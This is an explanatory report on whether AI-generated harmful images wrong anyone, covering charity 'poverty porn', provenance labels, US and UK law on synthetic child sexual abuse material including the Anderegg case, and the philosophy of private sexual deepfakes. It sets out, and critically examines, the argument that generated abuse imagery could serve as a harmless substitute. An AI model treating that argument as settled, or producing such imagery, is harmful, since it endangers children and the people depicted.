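# Does it matter whether a harmful image is real or AI-generated?

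## What makes an image harmful, and what makes it synthetic?

A synthetic image is a picture or video that a generative AI system has produced, wholly or in part. These systems turn a written description or an existing picture into a new picture, and the good ones now produce scenes that pass for photographs. Most uses are harmless, but some people use them to make pictures that demean a group, exploit somebody or show abuse. Pictures of this kind caused trouble long before the software existed.

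Part of the objection to harmful photographs has usually been about what happened in front of the camera. When an image is AI-generated, it is unclear how much of the objection still applies. Some people hold that an image can't hurt anyone if it depicts no real person. Others answer that viewers see the same thing either way, so the damage must be the same. Each view seems right about some images and wrong about others.

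The best recent figures concern sexual images. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said someone had generated non-consensual intimate imagery of them, meaning sexual images of a real adult made or shared without that person's consent. Reported incidents of harmful AI-generated content are rising, but victims often don't report what happened, and nobody has systematic data on how common the harm is.

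### Stereotyped and exploitative images

Stereotyped imagery presents a group through a fixed, usually demeaning, set of traits. For example, an image generator asked for an ordinary scene in an African or Indian town might return a picture of squalor. For *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India typed requests into several image generators and submitted the results they judged harmful. Some ordinary requests returned scenes of poverty or child labour. Because the students were looking for failures, their 26,139 examples can't be used to estimate how often this happens to casual users, but they show that it can happen without any ill will from the user.

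Researchers classify this as representational harm, which *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) describes as depictions that erase a group or show it in a demeaning light. Bond's guidelines for British aid charities, *Putting the people in the pictures first* (2024), borrow a point from the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie: stereotypes are a problem because they are incomplete, whether or not they are true. An accurate photograph of a hungry child becomes part of a stereotype when hungry children are all an audience ever sees of a country.

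Exploitative imagery uses a person's body, suffering or vulnerability for someone else's ends. Suppose a commuter films a man who has collapsed on a station platform and posts the clip for laughs. The objection is that the commuter uses the man's collapse to amuse people, even though the clip implies nothing about any group.

Many images are both harmful and synthetic. Aid workers call the most common kind "poverty porn". Fairpicture's guide for charities, *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI*, uses the term for content that sensationalises or objectifies people in poverty, crisis or trauma, or that solicits pity for them.

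### Four degrees of synthetic origin

The unedited photograph is at one end of the range from real to synthetic, but even it can contain invented detail, because phone cameras now run AI software before the picture reaches the screen. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) shows a car's number plate that a phone could not resolve at full zoom. The software sharpened it into the wrong characters, turning an R into an A and an M into an N. Most such inventions are harmless, such as a crisper edge or added texture, but the phone's owner has edited nothing and has no reason to suspect the result.

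An edited photograph is one that a camera recorded and somebody then changed. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate retouching, which alters the look of a picture and is meant to keep its content, from tampering, which adds or removes something in the scene. They also note that an alteration does not by itself make the information in the picture false, which matters for any rule about origin. A photographer who crops a busy market out of the frame without using AI, leaving one ragged child, may mislead more than one who lets AI remove the grain from a night shot. Bond forbids charities to crop, colour or edit a picture to heighten the impression of poverty, whatever the tool. This report counts an edited photograph as partly synthetic only if a generative system supplied some of what it shows.

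The third degree is the generated likeness of a real person. A likeness is the set of features, such as face, body or voice, by which others can recognise someone. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic image, video or audio clip that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Even a few features can be enough for recognition. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) describes the case of a man who sued the rapper Cardi B because an album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. The court left the jury to decide whether viewers could identify him.

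At the far end is the generated scene that contains no identifiable person: a crowd, a street, a face that belongs to nobody.

No technical line separates the last two. The same program can produce both, and the news industry's standard list of origins, IPTC's *Media Topic NewsCodes* (2024), has a single entry, "Created using Generative AI", that fits either. IPTC explains that its terms cover only how someone made a piece of media, not the intent behind it, and that it therefore left out the word "deepfake". Whether a generated face belongs to a real person depends on the world outside the image and on who is looking at it.

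Official definitions differ on what counts as synthetic. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a review by the US standards agency NIST, relies on the definition in President Biden's executive order on AI. That definition covers anything that algorithms have "significantly altered or generated", as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes, so it includes many edited photographs. The first draft of the European Commission's code on labelling distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted content, but the second draft dropped the distinction.

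### How a generator learns, and how people record what it did

Image generators learn from real photographs. Developers collect an enormous number of pictures with captions or labels, add random noise to them, and train a program to remove the noise using the caption as a guide. The trained program can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture the same way. Because its training pictures show so many people, it tends to produce a blended face. Given enough pictures of one person, as Bariach and colleagues explain, it can put that person into new settings, and users of some systems can supply those pictures themselves.

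Even an AI-generated image that depicts no real person depends on training images of real people, sometimes including victims of abuse. Bengio and colleagues report that a 2023 study found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse material (the term in law and child protection for sexual imagery of children) in an open dataset used to train popular image generators.

An image's provenance is what recorded, edited or generated it, whether or not anyone kept track. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, has designed a way to record provenance in a signed history attached to the file. Under the scheme in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), the first entry in that history is either "created" or "opened". A text-to-image tool enters "created" with a code for AI origin. An editing program that adds a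 generated sky to a holiday photograph enters "opened", refers to the original file and logs the addition. A cryptographic fingerprint links the history to the image, so any later change to the image breaks the match.

C2PA (2025) acknowledges that the scheme has limits. Histories can have gaps, and a valid signature shows that nobody has tampered with the record since it was signed, not that its contents are true. An image's origin also doesn't establish whether the person in it agreed to be depicted. *Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), a paper on licensed AI likenesses, contains sample records for a camera image and a generated one. Each gives the date, the source and whether AI generated the picture. The person's licence has to be in a separate record because a camera can photograph someone who refused and a generator can depict someone who signed a contract.

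A disclosure label is a notice to viewers that an image is AI-generated or altered. It may be based on a signed record of the image's history or only on the publisher's statement. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), labels are meant to help people recognise such content and so reduce deception and manipulation. The EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes from 2 August 2026.

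### Four routes to harm, and a test

An image can do harm in four ways, through its making, depiction, deception or influence. The making is harmful when people do harm to produce the image, such as beating a man in order to film it. The depiction is harmful when it degrades a person or group, for instance by showing them as filthy or subhuman. An image deceives when it causes a false belief. It influences people when it changes their attitudes or conduct, as when a landlord who has seen a hundred pictures of thieving migrants turns a migrant away.

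"Harm" is a loose word here, because some wrongs leave nobody worse off. A trespasser might cross a garden without the owner ever finding out, for example. Philosophers call this a harmless wrong, or a bare wronging, and the man on the station platform may have suffered one if he never hears of the clip.

The usual lists of harms don't separate these routes. Bariach and colleagues sort the harms of generated likenesses by kind, with damage to reputation as one category. But a fake can damage a woman's reputation because people believe it, which is deception, or humiliate her even though everybody knows it is fake, which is depiction. Any harm done in making an image happens before anyone views it, while deception and influence need an audience. Bariach and colleagues place most of the harm from generated likenesses at the point of distribution, since whoever generated the picture knows that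 it is artificial. But Bengio and colleagues point out that some content, above all child sexual abuse material, does harm even when viewers correctly identify it as synthetic.

We can test how much origin matters by comparing two images that look the same, one real and one AI-generated, and asking how their harms differ. If the real image records a beating, nobody suffered the beating shown in the generated image, so any objection to the generated image must rest on something else. The generated image may also cause harm that the real one doesn't, for example if viewers mistake it for a record of an event.

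Such pairs exist in practice. For *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of legal evidence, researchers created counterparts to authentic evidence photographs by running 200 written descriptions through six generators, which produced 1,200 images. One generator put a visible watermark in the corner, so they masked the bottom 8% of its images. The counterparts match the photographs in subject but not pixel for pixel, which is close enough for most purposes.

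The test has two weaknesses. First, a caption can change a picture's effect, so the caption, audience and place of publication have to stay the same, and adding a disclosure label counts as a separate change. Second, the test compares only one image with another. Stereotypes work by repetition, so if easier generation leads to a thousand pictures where there used to be ten, comparing single pictures will not show the effect of that increase.

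### A charity appeal in four versions

The running example is an appeal for money with a picture of a destitute woman sitting outside a tent in a refugee camp. The viewpoint is from above, an angle that Bond tells charities to avoid when the aim is to make someone seem more vulnerable. A short, accurate account of conditions in the camp appears under the picture. The picture, the account and the use of the money are the same in all four versions.

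In the first version, a photographer took the picture with her consent. Bond's standard for consent requires somebody to explain to her, in a language she understands, what the picture is for, that people she knows might see it, how long the charity will keep it and how she can withdraw. She also has to be told that she can refuse without any negative consequences. Bond warns that people who depend on a charity are likely to feel obliged to agree, but the example assumes that she agrees freely.

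In the second case, the photographer took the picture without asking, and the person pictured may never learn that the appeal exists. Bond advises charities never to assume consent from recognisable people in many refugee camps, because publication may put them or their families at risk.

In the third version, a member of the charity's staff typed a description into an image generator. The caption includes the words "this image is AI-generated" and a reason for using AI. Bond accepts two reasons, a tight budget and the danger a photograph would pose to a real person. The fourth version uses the same image without the notice.

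| Version | Was a real woman in front of the camera? | Did she agree? | What do donors learn about origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed with consent | Yes | Yes | Nothing beyond the caption |
| Photographed without consent | Yes | No | Nothing beyond the caption |
| Generated and labelled | No | There is no one to ask | That AI generated it, and why |
| Generated and unlabelled | No | There is no one to ask | Nothing beyond the caption |

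The generated versions are already common enough to have critics. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*, call the practice "poverty porn 2.0". According to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*, Arsenii Alenichev has collected more than 100 synthetic images from charity campaigns, and says charities use them because they are cheap and don't involve the bother of getting consent. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, describes a market in which sellers clearly mark such pictures as AI, so charities know what they are buying. Donors know only if the charity tells them. People who see the first, second or fourth version of the appeal cannot tell from the page which one it is.

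## If no one was abused to make an image, what harm is left?

Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case of an image whose production causes harm. Someone has to abuse a child for the abuse to be photographed, and that would be a crime even if nobody ever looked at the photograph. When an AI generates a picture that looks the same, no such crime seems to have taken place. So either the generated picture is much less bad than the photograph, or the abuse involved in making the photograph was not the only thing wrong with it.

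The problem became a practical one in 2023. That year the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, counted more than 20,000 explicit, apparently AI-generated pictures that users of one dark-web forum had posted within a month. Its analysts judged 27% of the pictures they assessed to be illegal under UK law. In 2024 the IWF received nearly five times as many reports containing actionable AI-generated material as in 2023. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), gives both figures. They depend on where people looked, so they are better evidence of growth than of the total amount.

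### Why US law treats the photograph as part of the abuse

American judges have had to explain what is wrong with a photograph of abuse. The First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, stops the government from banning a picture merely because people find it vile. There is a narrow exception for obscenity. A work is obscene only if, by community standards, it appeals as a whole to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

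The separate rule for images of children comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Ferber* (1982). New York had made it a crime to promote a sexual performance by a child under 16, and prosecutors won a conviction against a bookshop owner who had sold two films to an undercover officer. The state's highest court overturned the conviction because the statute contained no obscenity test and so, in that court's view, might also cover medical textbooks.

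The Supreme Court reversed that decision for five reasons. Using children as sexual subjects harms them. Obscenity is the wrong test, because a child suffers the same harm whether or not the film offends anybody. Selling the films gives people a financial motive to make more. The films have very little value as expression. Earlier rulings had already left other categories of speech unprotected. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor added in a concurrence that New York didn't have to exempt even works of serious merit, according to *New York v. Ferber*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University.

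The Court tied the film to the abuse in two ways. Sales of the film pay for the next one, and the film is a permanent record, so its circulation adds to the child's injury for years. Even in 1982, then, the making was only part of the harm. A picture that is not a photograph may do similar harm as it circulates.

Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court extended the rule into the home. Police had found photographs of sexually posed adolescents in an Ohio man's home. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which held that a state may not punish somebody for keeping obscene material in his own house, because the government has no business controlling what people read or watch there. The Court ruled against him, saying that Ohio's aim was to destroy a market that depends on the exploitation of children rather than to improve his mind, and that punishing buyers was a reasonable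 way to pursue that aim.

### The images that the Supreme Court protected

In 1996 Congress widened the federal ban to cover any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Congress was thinking of computer graphics, but the wording also covered films with young-looking adult actors and, read literally, some Renaissance paintings. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

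In the majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Anthony Kennedy focused on how the image is made. The law in *Ferber* had targeted the record of a crime, but the 1996 provision banned speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". Kennedy noted that the *Ferber* justices had relied on this difference. They had suggested that a film-maker with a serious purpose could use an older actor who looked young, which Congress had since made a crime as well. The provision had no exception for merit, so Kennedy worried that it could apply to adaptations of *Romeo and Juliet*.

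The government had four further arguments, none of which depended on abuse during production:

- Adults might use the images to seduce children. Kennedy replied that they might use cartoons and candy too, and that the state can punish the adults who do it.
- The images might whet the appetites of people with a sexual interest in children. A mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough for a ban, Kennedy wrote, and the government had shown only a remote connection to actual abuse.
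- The images might sustain the market for photographs of real abuse. Kennedy found this implausible. If buyers could not tell the two apart, few producers would risk prison by abusing a child.
- The images might make it harder to prove that a photograph shows a real child. Kennedy answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to get at unlawful speech.

Kennedy decided who has to prove harm, and how directly, but he did not find that the images are harmless. The Court also left in place the ordinary ban on obscenity and a separate ban on altered pictures of real children. Nobody had challenged the second ban, and Kennedy thought those pictures were closer to the ones in *Ferber* because they involved the interests of real children.

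Some justices thought better computer-made images could make prosecutions harder. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, whose dissent PBS (2002) quoted, thought Congress could ban images "virtually indistinguishable" from real ones to keep the existing laws enforceable. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that the government might one day have a compelling reason to ban a narrow class of such images, if defendants could escape conviction by claiming that their photographs were computer-made.

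### The Anderegg case

Congress tried again in 2003 with a law against obscene images of minors, which states that the minor need not exist. Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, faces four charges under it, for production, distribution, transfer to a minor, and possession of images that prosecutors say he made with an AI generator. The government concedes that the images do not depict any actual child and that nobody can link them to one. The case therefore very nearly raises the question of what is wrong with an image when nobody was harmed in making it.

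A trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal. Judge Lee (2026) wrote for the panel in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* that *Stanley* applies because the indictment describes obscene images in a man's home. The government argued that the computer had crossed state lines, but the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. It also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene images of adults, and Lee replied that the decision had depended on the images being in the home, whatever they showed.

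The charge could still have stood under *Osborne* if the government had shown a comparable need to protect real children. But the government offered the same four reasons that Kennedy had rejected, with little new evidence for any of them. Lee wrote that the judges had "some misgivings" about applying such an old ruling to current technology, but that only the Supreme Court could change it.

The other three charges stand. In another appeals court, a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving obscene anime images argued that the children in them were fictional. He lost, as CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reports, because the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children are real or not. Taken together, the rulings produce this arrangement, although the last column of the third row binds courts in only three states:

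| Image | Making or distributing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Altered picture of a real child | Crime; the 2002 ruling left the ban in place | Crime |
| Generated image of a fictional child, obscene | Crime under the 2003 law | Protected |
| Generated image of a fictional child, not obscene | Protected | Protected |

The third row fits poorly with how image generators work. The *Stanley* justices were thinking of someone who had acquired a film that other people made. A person who generates an image at home makes and possesses it within the same few seconds, but can be prosecuted for making it and not for possessing it.

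Two law scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, want the Supreme Court to revisit the issue. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the justices in 2002 could not have imagined image generation at this scale. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the Anderegg ruling shows the Court needs to clarify the law. Two of the three appeal judges in that case also asked for guidance if a suitable case arises. No news of a rehearing or a petition to the Supreme Court had appeared by early December 2026.

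### A country where the child need not exist

In Britain, it makes little difference to guilt whether there was a real child. The Protection of Children Act 1978, as amended in 1994, covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. If the overall impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats them as one. Keeping such an image at home is also a crime. A British court has already imprisoned a man who made abuse images with AI.

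British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament on free-speech grounds, so Parliament could ban these images without saying whom they harm. British prosecutors therefore don't have to argue over whether the child in an image existed, an argument American prosecutors fear losing. But the law also doesn't state the reason for the ban. Resemblance to a photograph of abuse cannot be the whole reason, because that doesn't explain why the resemblance itself is bad. Many people also don't know about the ban. In a 2024 survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 40% of British adults either thought AI-generated abuse material was legal or were not sure.

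### Is it true that no one was abused?

Everything so far has taken for granted that a generated image has no victim. The premise is often false, for several unrelated reasons.

One remaining harm comes from the training data. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found abuse images in LAION-5B, an open dataset that lists about five billion captioned images. Its publishers later removed the links he had found, but developers had already trained early versions of the Stable Diffusion image generator on data that included some of the material. Survivors have a complaint about this regardless of what the generator produces. If circulating images of their abuse injures them, then copying those images into a commercial training set without their knowledge seems to injure them in the same way.

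The argument from training data is weaker when applied to any particular picture. Hundreds of abuse images among five billion is less than one in a million, and removing them might not have changed most outputs at all. The link is much closer when someone deliberately builds a model from records of abuse, which has also happened. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that synthetic material is built on datasets containing existing abuse images "and/or images of real children", but these two cases differ in an important way. Every image generator depends in some sense on pictures of real children, because ordinary family photographs are all over the internet, but only some depend on pictures of abuse. A developer who filtered the data properly would avoid this objection, so it applies to certain generators and not to generated images in general.

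In his separate concurrence, Lee raised a version of the argument that could matter more in court. If people want photographs of abuse to train models on, generated images may increase demand for those photographs. That would make the market reasoning of *Osborne* relevant to computer images, which Kennedy had thought it was not. The government hadn't made this argument, and Lee said the record was too thin to judge it.

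The premise also fails when the image shows a real child. At a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used AI to generate sexual images of female classmates and passed them around. The girls had never used the software. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. Most of the harms it records concern representation, dignity and psychological damage. The collection draws on sources such as news reports and lawsuits, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

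In a survey by Thorn, an American child-safety charity, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. Among reports of financial sexual extortion where analysts could identify the offender's tactics, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery of the child. Because the child fears what classmates and parents will think, a fake picture can frighten them into paying as well as a real one can. Whether the same objection applies to an adult's likeness depends on consent, which children cannot give.

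The third group is people whose abuse was recorded years ago. Offenders have generated new images in the likeness of known survivors. The survivor may have escaped the abuse long ago, and the new image shows something that never happened to them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider it almost certain that the known effects of circulation, including post-traumatic symptoms, shame and self-blame, persist when people alter or multiply the material. They also suggest that survivors might come to doubt their own memories. This fear is reasonable but so far untested, since they say it is not yet clear whether this kind of abuse produces its own pattern of trauma.

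The permanent-record argument from *Ferber* does not quite fit here, because the new image records nothing. But the injury *Ferber* described was to a living person who knows that strangers are looking at her, and the survivor suffers that injury in full.

### The case for a harmless substitute

The remaining case is an image of a child who doesn't exist, made by a generator that wasn't trained on images of abuse. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri discussed roughly this kind of computer-generated material in 2018, before the current generators appeared. Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarize the argument as two claims. The first is that making and using the material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved. The second is that in some cases it could prevent offences against real children by giving people with a sexual interest in children another outlet.

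Getting from there to a policy takes more steps than two. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody abused a child to make the image, and it depicts no real child.
2. An image with no victim in its making or its subject is not wrong in itself to make or to look at.
3. Some people who would otherwise look at photographs of abuse, or abuse a child, would make do with generated images.
4. The images would not lead a comparable number of other people into offending.
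5. Any remaining costs of having the images around are smaller than the harm they prevent.

Therefore a society that cares about protecting children should tolerate the images, or even supply them under supervision.

Someone who accepts that the image is not wrong in itself already has a reason to leave its owner alone, whatever its effect on abuse. That is close to the position in *Stanley*. The claim that such images prevent abuse goes further, because it uses the safety of children, the usual reason for a ban, as a reason for permission. It is also an empirical claim, which philosophers can't settle by reasoning.

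Kennedy made a commercial version of the same argument when he said that indistinguishable images would drive real ones off the market. This assumes that the people who want these pictures don't care whether a child was hurt. Some may want them because the abuse was real, and for them a generated image is no substitute, however good it looks. We can't use reports of detected material to check Kennedy's prediction, because they cover only what was found, not everything offenders produced.

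Ó Ciardha and colleagues raise several objections to the argument. They dispute that the typical image has no victim, for the reasons in the previous section, and they reject the comparison with supervised drug programmes that supporters of harm reduction tend to have in mind. A clinic hands out measured doses under observation, whereas people use generated images without supervision or limit, sometimes in online communities that tell them nothing is wrong. Users can also make images more extreme than anything in circulation, which Moen and Sterri weren't considering in 2018. Finally, the argument was about adults with a settled sexual interest in children, while many of the people now making such images are teenagers targeting classmates.

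Most of these replies address generated material as people now use it. They have less force against a tightly supervised scheme with wholly fictional images, as the reviewers accept. The reviewers leave open the possibility that carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from what they call AI CSAM, might help some individuals live without offending, provided that it cannot depict real children and is not built from representations of them. So their disagreement with Moen and Sterri is mostly about whether conclusions about a hypothetical scheme apply to the images people are actually making.

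### Seven harms and the evidence for each

The reviewers also set out seven categories of harm from AI-generated abuse material. Their evidence comes from surveys, charity reports, journalism and older research on people who used photographs of abuse, and some of these sources are stronger than others. The substitution argument covers only images of fictional children, so it also matters whether each harm can arise when the child is fictional.

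| Harm | What supports it | Possible if the child is fictional? |
|---|---|---|
| Depicting real children | Surveys, casework, research on survivors whose abuse images circulated | No |
| Coercion, grooming and sexual extortion | Counts of extortion reports; accounts of grooming from child-protection groups | Grooming yes, extortion rarely |
| Normalisation and desensitisation | Theory, and studies of people who used photographs of abuse | Yes |
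| Gateway to offending | Theory, similar studies, and posts on offender forums | Yes |
| Young people exploiting their peers | Surveys and reported school cases | No |
| Weaker protection and detection | Accounts from police and child-protection bodies | Yes |
| Production for profit | Journalism, charity casework and prosecutions, for the existence of a trade; conjecture, for its effect on demand for photographs | Yes |

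The evidence is strongest for harms that require a real child. For harms that would remain if the child were fictional, it comes mainly from theory or from studies of people who viewed other material. The exception is the difficulty these images create for investigators, which few people dispute, though nobody has measured it well.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues say their case does not depend on speculation about what the material might lead to, which is fair for the first category in the table. On normalisation and escalation, however, they mostly write about what "may" or "could" happen, and they concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between beliefs that minimise harm and the risk of offending. The paper discloses that one of the three, Rebecca Portnoff, works at Thorn, whose surveys it cites. That doesn't make the surveys wrong, but independent replications would help.

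Finally, the reviewers put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that such material is harmless, or less harmful, because they consider that an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Kennedy put the burden on the other side, demanding a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" from anyone who wanted a ban. The evidence is so weak that the choice of who bears the burden nearly decides the outcome. A court has good reason to place it on those who want a ban, since a wrong conviction sends someone to prison for a picture. A company that refuses to let its generator produce such pictures risks no one's liberty, so it can reasonably put the burden where the reviewers do.

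### What researchers know about substitution and escalation

The main evidence for substitution comes from studies of whole populations. A 2011 study of the Czech Republic by Milton Diamond and colleagues is one of several that link wider access to pornography, including abuse material, with lower rates of sexual offending. It compared the years before and after 1989, when the communist ban on pornography ended. Policing, the reporting of crime and much of daily life also changed in those years, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues caution that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. The Czech study also concerned photographs, and making them had victims whatever happened to the crime rate.

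The main evidence for escalation comes from people who view abuse material. In 2022 Tegan Insoll and colleagues reported an anonymous survey, in several languages, of people who did so on the dark web. Those who looked more often, and at more extreme material, were more likely to have sought contact with children, particularly online. Many respondents feared that their behaviour would escalate. The survey is useful because such people rarely talk to researchers. But the respondents chose to take part, and the association doesn't show whether the viewing or the contact came first. Someone with a stronger sexual interest in children might well do more of both.

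Lee looked through the research for the Anderegg opinion and found it inconclusive. The United States Sentencing Commission, a federal agency that studies punishment, reported in 2021 that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offence. This figure doesn't show that viewing causes such conduct, because it includes conduct that came before the offence, and people whom police catch are not typical of everyone who views the images. In 2012 the same agency concluded that most research did not show that viewing alone, without other risk factors, causes sexual offences. A 2009 study that Lee also cites describes three explanations that fit the same facts. Fantasies may encourage the behaviour, people may be reliving what they have already done, or something else, such as a high sex drive, may cause both the fantasies and the behaviour.

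Almost all of this research is about photographs. The evidence on generated images is little more than anecdote, such as the IWF's report that some forum users talk of sharing AI images as a "gateway" to the real thing. This shows that some offenders hope for escalation, but not that it happens.

In principle, an experiment would show whether generated images affect how likely people are to abuse children. Researchers would recruit people with a sexual interest in children, give generated images to a random half of them, and compare how many in each group went on to offend. In most places, supplying the images would be a crime. The researchers would be measuring the abuse of children who never agreed to bear the risk, and if the images did cause escalation, the researchers would have caused some of that abuse. They also could not stop the comparison group from finding images elsewhere.

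A trial would also need a very large number of participants. Suppose 2% of the comparison group would offend during the study and the images cut this to 1%, which would be a large effect. The trial would need roughly 2,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this. If police learned of only one offence in five, it would need nearly 12,000 in each. These rates are invented, but any realistic rates would lead to the same difficulty, because the offences are uncommon and mostly hidden, and participants who admitted to them would incriminate themselves.

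Researchers can still compare places before and after a change in the law, or follow people who seek help to avoid offending. Such studies might eventually shift opinion, but they will have some of the same problems as the Czech study.

### The cost of finding out who is real

A generated image can harm a real child without depicting one or changing anybody's behaviour. When police receive a photograph of abuse, they first need to know whether there is a child to find. Once generated images become realistic enough, police have to establish whether the child exists before deciding where to look. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe delays in urgent cases and strain on forensic units. They give no figure for the hours lost, and their evidence is largely what investigators and child-protection bodies say.

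An analyst who mistakes a generated image for a photograph wastes time, but one who mistakes a photograph for a generated image may leave a child with an abuser. Any careful analyst will therefore treat doubtful images as real, so a convincing fake takes up about as much effort as a photograph until someone proves it was generated.

Companies that report material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, choose whether to mark it as AI-generated. Some do when they are confident, or when their own service produced the image. Others don't, sometimes because they fear mislabeling a picture of a real child in danger. So the center often gets reports that don't indicate an image's origin, and has to sort them itself. Signed provenance records could help with images from companies that attach them, but people who make abuse material have no reason to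 cooperate.

This harm comes from deceiving investigators, so it depends on how realistic the image is. An obvious cartoon takes up almost none of their time. The harm also depends on the image reaching them, so it is a better argument against distribution than against possession. An image that never leaves its maker's computer takes up nobody's time unless police seize the computer and have to examine every file on it.

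The government raised both problems, the wasted searches and the difficulty of proving that a child is real, in the Anderegg appeal. It lost because Kennedy had already rejected the argument in 2002, when it was still a prediction. Lee wrote in the concurrence that, according to some experts, the day Thomas had foreseen may have arrived, and cited testimony to Congress that AI-generated reports are adding to the load on law enforcement. The courts still have no measurement of these problems. If police forces recorded how long they spend establishing that a child does not exist, and how many real cases wait in the meantime, the government could give the next court evidence it did not have in 2002.

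## Does using a real person's likeness without consent wrong them even if the image is fake?

Adults, unlike children, can consent to appear in a sexual image, but an adult shown in a sexual deepfake has almost never done so. If the fake gets out, colleagues and relatives see it, and the person shown may lose sleep, work or a relationship. That damage is easy to see, but it is harder to say whether the maker had already wronged the person before anyone else saw the image.

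In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a hypothetical case in which a deepfake does no damage. A man takes videos that a woman has posted of herself online and uses an AI program to make a sexual deepfake of her, knowing that she would disapprove. She can never find out, and nobody else can ever see the file. Öhman thought most people would still say that the man had done something wrong, but would not say so if he had only fantasised about her.

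### Why a secret deepfake is a puzzle

Öhman set out the problem as three claims:

1. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. If nobody else can ever see or learn of the deepfake, it does not differ from the fantasy in any way that matters morally.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. We therefore have to accept secret deepfakes, condemn ordinary fantasies, or find a morally relevant difference between them.

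Effort doesn't seem to explain why making a deepfake of someone would be worse than fantasizing about them. A long, elaborate daydream is no worse than a brief one, and a deepfake now takes very little work. Unlike a fantasy, a deepfake exists as a file, but it is not obvious why that should matter if the file is never shared.

The philosopher John Danaher replied in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2020) that people do share sexual deepfakes and use them to humiliate and intimidate. He knew of no deepfake that was certain to stay private, and was not sure what he would think of one that was. This is a good reply in practice. Laptops get stolen and friends fall out, so almost anyone who keeps such a file exposes the woman it depicts to a risk she never accepted.

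But a man who makes such an image of a woman on an offline computer and deletes it an hour later has exposed her to hardly any risk. If he has still done something seriously wrong, the reason must be something other than the risk. The philosophers Story and Jenkins argued in 2023 that distributing such images is wrong in itself, but they doubted that making one purely for private use is. Kirkpatrick (2026) disagrees with them in *Deepfakes at face value*, and much of the recent debate is about who is right.

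### Öhman's answer: look at the practice

Öhman's own solution uses an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that the right answer to a question depends on how much detail we include when we describe things. If we describe the secret deepfake as something person A does with pictures of person B, it is no worse than a fantasy. But if we describe it as part of a practice, we have to mention that men make most of these images and that nearly all the targets are women. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. Öhman argues that this practice, unlike sexual fantasy in general, helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even though nobody can trace that effect to any single video.

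Öhman's appeal to the oppression of women explains why a sexual deepfake of a famous actress seems worse to many people than one of a powerful male politician. But Danaher points out that feminists have long made the same criticism of all pornography, so it inherits the dispute over whether pornography has a fixed social meaning. He also thinks it would condemn private drawings, which Öhman hoped to treat differently because men do not commonly use them to oppress women. Kirkpatrick suspects that most people would think a rich, white, heterosexual man was wronged too if he were the target.

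Another problem is that Öhman explains why women in general have a complaint, but not why the woman in the picture has one of her own. On this view, the man who made the secret deepfake did nothing worse than daydream if his act is considered alone. It is strange to tell her that her grievance is only her share of one that all women have.

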